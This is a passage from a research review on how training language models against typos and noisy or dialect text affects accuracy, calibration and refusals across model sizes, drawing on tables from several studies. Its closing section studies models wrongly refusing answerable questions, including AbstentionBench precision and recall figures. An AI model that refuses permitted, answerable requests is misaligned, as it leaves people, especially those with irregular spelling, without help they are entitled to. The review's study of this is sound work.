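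It is uncertain how well these gains would carry over to real learners, because all three studies used programs to generate their errors. Tan and colleagues asked crowdworkers what kind of person, if any, might have written their altered sentences. For the questions, 54% of the ratings were "a second-language speaker" and only 6% were "no human", although native speakers of American English chose "no human" 14% of the time. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their search finds the errors that hurt a model most, which are not necessarily the ones learners make.

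Dialect speakers might benefit from the same approach. Pan and colleagues found 20 grammar rules that significantly lower accuracy. Nine of these occur in more than one dialect, so training on a handful of rules could help several groups at once. They proposed this training but did not test it.

### The closest thing to a direct test

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) comes closest to testing a calibration-trained model on dialect text. It evaluates Jev, a commercial decision model that its developer trains to give calibrated probabilities, using an unpublished method. On a task of naming the dialect features in Indian English text, Jev's ECE was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models tested. Its median ECE on the other short-text tasks was 0.157.

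That is encouraging, but labelling a dialect is a different task from answering someone who speaks it. There is no indication that Jev was trained on perturbed text, and there was no matched control. Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another. Jev's ECE was 0.538 when it rated the empathy in supportive conversations.

A direct test would not be hard to run. Reusens and colleagues have published their prompts, which include tasks with known answers and are labeled by whether the writer is a native speaker. A researcher could give these prompts to a robustly trained model and its matched control, using the same abstention rule for both. If the training harms non-native writers, the signed gap would fall further on their prompts than on native speakers' prompts, or the model would withhold more correct answers from them.

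## Whether the costs shrink with larger models and more pretraining

There is no good evidence that robust training harms larger models less. One study trained models of two sizes with the same noise and found almost no loss of clean accuracy in either, so there was little loss that a larger model could have avoided. Nobody appears to have made that comparison for underconfidence or refusals.

Most research on model size tests whether larger models handle noise better without being trained for it. They often do, though with many exceptions, but these results provide little evidence about how much robust training would harm larger models' performance on clean or harmlessly noisy text.

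### Two questions about size

The hypothetical accuracies below show how the two questions can have opposite answers.

| Model | Clean text, ordinary training | Noisy text, ordinary training | Clean text, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% | 79% |
| Large | 92% | 88% | 90% |

Noise lowers the large model's accuracy by four points and the small model's by ten. Robust training lowers clean accuracy by two points for the large model and by only one for the small model. The large model also has less to gain from the training, so even a small loss of clean accuracy might not be worth it.

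Larger models and more pretraining could reduce some causes of the costs. A larger model is less likely to underfit its perturbed training examples because it has more capacity. More pretraining can make up for a small fine-tuning set because the pretraining data already contains many misspelled words. Either might also help a model recognise noise and set its confidence on noisy text separately.

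Scale cannot recover information that the noise has removed. If a question about a safe dose has lost the name of the drug, a larger model can only make a better guess. Scale doesn't correct wrong labels either, and a larger model may learn them more exactly.

### The same training noise at two sizes

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned a small and a large version of each of two open models on about 123,000 instructions with answers. They altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions, divided equally among six kinds of change. One removed stop words such as "the" and "of". The other five shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, at a rate of about one word in four. They left the answers unchanged, along with any text that an instruction referred to.

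The table shows results on unaltered tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and GSM8K has school maths problems. The third column gives the score after training on clean instructions, and the others give the percentage-point change from that score after training on noisy ones.

| Model | Test | Clean training | 25% noisy | 50% noisy | 75% noisy | 100% noisy |
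|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | BBH | 66.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| | GSM8K | 80.6 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | MMLU | 85.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | BBH | 83.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| | GSM8K | 90.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | MMLU | 65.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| | BBH | 63.0 | +3.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +3.2 |
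| | GSM8K | 58.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | MMLU | 78.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| | BBH | 81.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| | GSM8K | 82.3 | −0.2 | −2.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

On average, noisy training raised the small models' scores by 0.2 points and lowered the large models' by 0.2, but neither average is distinguishable from zero.

The small models' gain comes entirely from Llama 8B's two jumps of about three points on BBH. Without that model's BBH results, the small models' average change is zero. The jumps look like a quirk of the test. After clean training, Llama 8B scored 63.0 on unaltered BBH instructions and 63.4 when a quarter of them were noisy. The version trained with 50% noise scored 62.7 and 64.4 under the same two conditions. Noise should not help, so the scores near 63 are probably too low.

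The standard deviations that Alajrami and colleagues report over three runs probably don't show how much scores vary between training runs. They are 0.0 for every model on MMLU, and three separately trained models would hardly ever score the same, so the runs seem to repeat the test on one trained model. Several changes on these unaltered tests are larger than the reported deviations, which never exceed 0.4 points, but variation between training runs could explain even Llama 70B's loss of 2.1 points on GSM8K. That loss appears at 50% noise and almost disappears at 100%, which would be unexpected if noise caused it.

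The training method may also have kept the losses small. Alajrami and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, for one pass through the data. Even clean training changed Qwen's MMLU score by no more than 0.1 points at either size. A developer who retrains every parameter for longer could see larger losses.

In the same experiment, noise did not consistently hurt the larger models less. When every test instruction was noisy, the clean-trained Qwen models lost 5.4 points on MMLU at 7B and 5.3 at 72B, while the Llama models lost 5.1 points at 8B and 6.7 at 70B. On BBH, however, Qwen 7B lost 16.2 points and Qwen 72B lost 13.0.

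Alajrami and colleagues conclude that the larger models benefited substantially from noisy training, while the gains of the smaller ones were inconsistent. The figures don't show such a clear split. On fully noisy tests, training with 100% noise raised Llama 70B's score by 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.7 on BBH, but Qwen 72B gained only 0.1 and nothing. The largest gain, 3.2 points on BBH, went to Qwen 7B. (The noisy GSM8K scores are hard to interpret, because they rise as more of the instructions become noisy.)

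An example from Llama 70B illustrates the limit on what scale can do. After training on 100% noise, the model still picked the phrase with the right adjective order when the question contained the misspelling "sntnc", but it chose wrongly when the question was missing two words and read "Which has the correct adjective".

### Adversarial training across sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared many more model sizes, training classifiers built on Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text, searching for those most likely to make the classifier answer wrongly. These tokens usually look like gibberish.

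Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. In each round, the classifier trained on 1,000 examples, at most 800 of which contained an attack. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not grow.

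The study reports that clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved during training, even in small models, so there was no loss for larger models to reduce. The likely reason is that the attack only adds text, whereas word substitution replaces evidence. A film review with ten meaningless tokens at the end still contains all its original words, so a classifier can learn to ignore the ending without ignoring any evidence.

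Howe and colleagues compare each model with itself before the extra training rounds, so the additional training on clean examples could have hidden a small drop in performance. Their result on training examples still suggests that size helps indirectly. If a larger model needs fewer attacked examples for the same protection, its developer can keep more of the training data clean.

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) report a less favourable result in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They fine-tuned BLOOM-7B to find the names of people, places and organisations, once on clean text and once on text with simulated typing errors. Training on the noisy text lowered the model's F1 score on clean text by 2.0 to 2.2 points in English, Spanish and French. It raised the score on noisy text by 0.5 to 2.7 points, with an average gain of 1.6, which is smaller than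 the loss on clean text. All of the training text in the noisy run contained errors, and names are often recognisable only by their spelling.

BLOOM still lost clean accuracy at seven billion parameters, while much smaller classifiers trained against added tokens lost none. The kind of noise and the share of clean examples seem to matter more for clean accuracy than model size. A proper test would vary model size while training on noise that clearly lowers clean accuracy, and no study has done this.

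### Adversarial pretraining

Some earlier research added perturbations to pretraining itself. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) pretrained BERT for a million steps. Their method, ALUM, added a consistency loss on perturbed embeddings in the second half. Their control was trained for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about the same time.

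| Test | Ordinary pretraining, same time | ALUM |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a passage, or declining (F1) | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 85.0% | 85.8% |
| Answering questions despite a misleading added sentence (F1) | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Sentence pairs written to fool models | 47.8% | 50.1% |

ALUM improved results on both ordinary and adversarial tests. It still helped RoBERTa-large, even though that model had been pretrained on about 12 times as much text as BERT. Another 100,000 ordinary training steps raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the second test from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%.

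These models have well under a billion parameters, and the adversarial tests contain deliberately difficult questions, not typos. The results fit the later finding that embedding perturbation rarely harms clean accuracy in fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence about current models, which are pretrained on far more text, much of it noisy.

### Whether larger models cope better with noise

Larger models usually lose a smaller share of their accuracy to typos, but they may lose just as many points. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on tasks in up to 12 languages. They based the typos on each language's keyboard layout and the way people type. The table shows the drop for the nine instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%. The drops in points are calculated from the reported scores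 and percentages.

| Family and sizes | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: 1B, 4B, 12B | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
| OLMo: 1B, 7B, 13B | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, though not immune. This holds for Gemma and OLMo when the loss is measured as a percentage of the clean-text score. But the largest Gemma model lost almost as many points as the smallest, and its percentage loss is lower mainly because it scored 61 on clean text, while the smallest scored 24. Measuring the loss in points may also make small models look more robust than they are, since a model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers to lose.

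*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on ordinary text split into unusual tokens, a change that typos also cause. When models answered questions about a passage, the results followed a similar pattern. The relative loss fell from 14.7% for Qwen3-4B to 10.8% for Qwen3-14B, but both models lost about seven points. Robustness did improve with size on maths problems, where clean scores hardly changed but the loss fell from about nine points to seven.

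Losses from real typos show no simple trend with model size either. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues collected misspellings that Wikipedia editors had corrected and added them to two of their three tasks, using simulated errors in the third. Across five sizes of mT5, the average loss was 2.5 points at 0.3 billion parameters, 3.0 at 0.6 billion and 2.3 at 13 billion. BLOOM-7B lost 4.3 points and Falcon-7B lost 3.7, both more than either of two older models with fewer than 0.3 billion parameters.

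They attribute mT5's advantage mainly to its pretraining, since it was trained on far more text than the others. This can't fully explain it, because BLOOM and Falcon were also trained on more text than the two older models. They suggest that models trained to predict the next word have more trouble recognising names. The averages are also a little unfair to the older models. On the name task, mT5-13B scored only 45 on clean text, compared with 90 for the older mBERT, so its score had less room to fall.

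The most recent studies also disagree about size:

- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a steady improvement in models that choose from supplied options. Typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of the decisions of a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 6.0% of those of a 9-billion-parameter one.
- *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear correlation between size and robustness, and suggests that the quality of the pretraining data matters.
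- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at recognising what users want. Qwen2-7B had the best clean accuracy but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size.

Training and answer format can matter as much as size. In the first of these studies, a decision model with 4 billion parameters changed 8.0% of its decisions, while the general-purpose model it was built on changed 10.7% or 14.9%, depending on the required answer format.

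Much larger models still have trouble with typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard errors at a rate of 10% lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 88% to 77% in its standard mode. In its thinking mode, where it reasons before answering, the model lost an average of 14.7 points over all tasks, the most of any frontier system in the comparison. Each task had only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Korean typos also lowered the accuracy of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026).

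Robust training helps less when a model already handles noise well. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested event detection in Bangla text and found that noise hurt generative models less than encoder models, though the encoders were more accurate on clean text. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text helped both, but it helped the encoders more. Robust training may therefore be less worthwhile for a large generative model, because the benefit is smaller even if the drawbacks stay the same.

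### Underconfidence

The effect of model size on accuracy does not reliably predict its effect on confidence. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text. Heavy typos lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The larger models in each family lost less accuracy under heavy noise, but their Brier scores did not consistently worsen less. The same was true of another measure of confidence, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. None of the models had robust training, so the results cover confidence on noisy text but not underconfidence on clean text.

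The effect of robust training on clean confidence can only be estimated. If a model learns a single confidence level for clean and noisy text, and half of its training examples are noisy, it becomes underconfident on clean text by half the percentage points of accuracy it loses to noise. Under these assumptions, the typo results for Gemma imply underconfidence of 1.2 points for the smallest model, 1.5 for the middle one and 1.1 for the largest. The largest model loses a smaller percentage of its accuracy to typos, but its estimated underconfidence is barely lower than the smallest model's.

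A penalty that flattens the output lowers high confidence most, so it can affect better models more. With four options and a weight of 0.2 on the uniform distribution, an otherwise calibrated model that is right 60% of the time becomes 7 points underconfident, and one right 95% of the time becomes 14 points underconfident. A developer who reuses a penalty tuned on a small model could therefore make a large model's confidence much too low.

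Other effects of size could offset this. A larger model may learn to distinguish noisy text from clean text and keep its confidence high on the clean text. But a model can recognise noise without adjusting its confidence, as LLaDA-8B's almost unchanged confidence on noisy problems showed. A larger model can also memorise its noisy training examples more easily, which would make it overconfident instead.

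Nobody has measured which of these effects dominates. The NOVA experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and neither Alajrami and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues measured confidence. Developers should therefore measure the signed gap at the model size they plan to release, even if a smaller version passed the test.

### Refusals

Model size barely affects how often models abstain when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. One unanswerable question asks how much medicine to give a dog, and states the dose in milligrams per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained almost equally often when they should have.

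That result concerns recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Robust training might cause the opposite mistake, abstaining on questions that have answers. The closest evidence is precision, the share of abstentions that are justified. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high, but high precision doesn't rule out a noticeable number of wrong refusals. On a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a model that refuses 60 of the former and 7 of the latter has a precision of about 90%. If only one question in a hundred were unanswerable, as might be the case in ordinary use, most of that model's refusals would be mistakes.

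Training and instructions changed abstention much more than size did. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained on 24% fewer unanswerable questions, on average, than the models they came from. They often produced reasoning that included doubts, followed by a definite answer. A prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision.

Refusals after robust training would probably also depend more on how the training rewards abstention than on the number of parameters. A larger model might refuse people with irregular spelling less often because it understands more of what they write, or more often if the training has taught it to treat irregular spelling as a reason for doubt. To find out, researchers would have to train small and large versions of a model in the same way and count how often each refuses answerable questions with typos compared with its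 own control.
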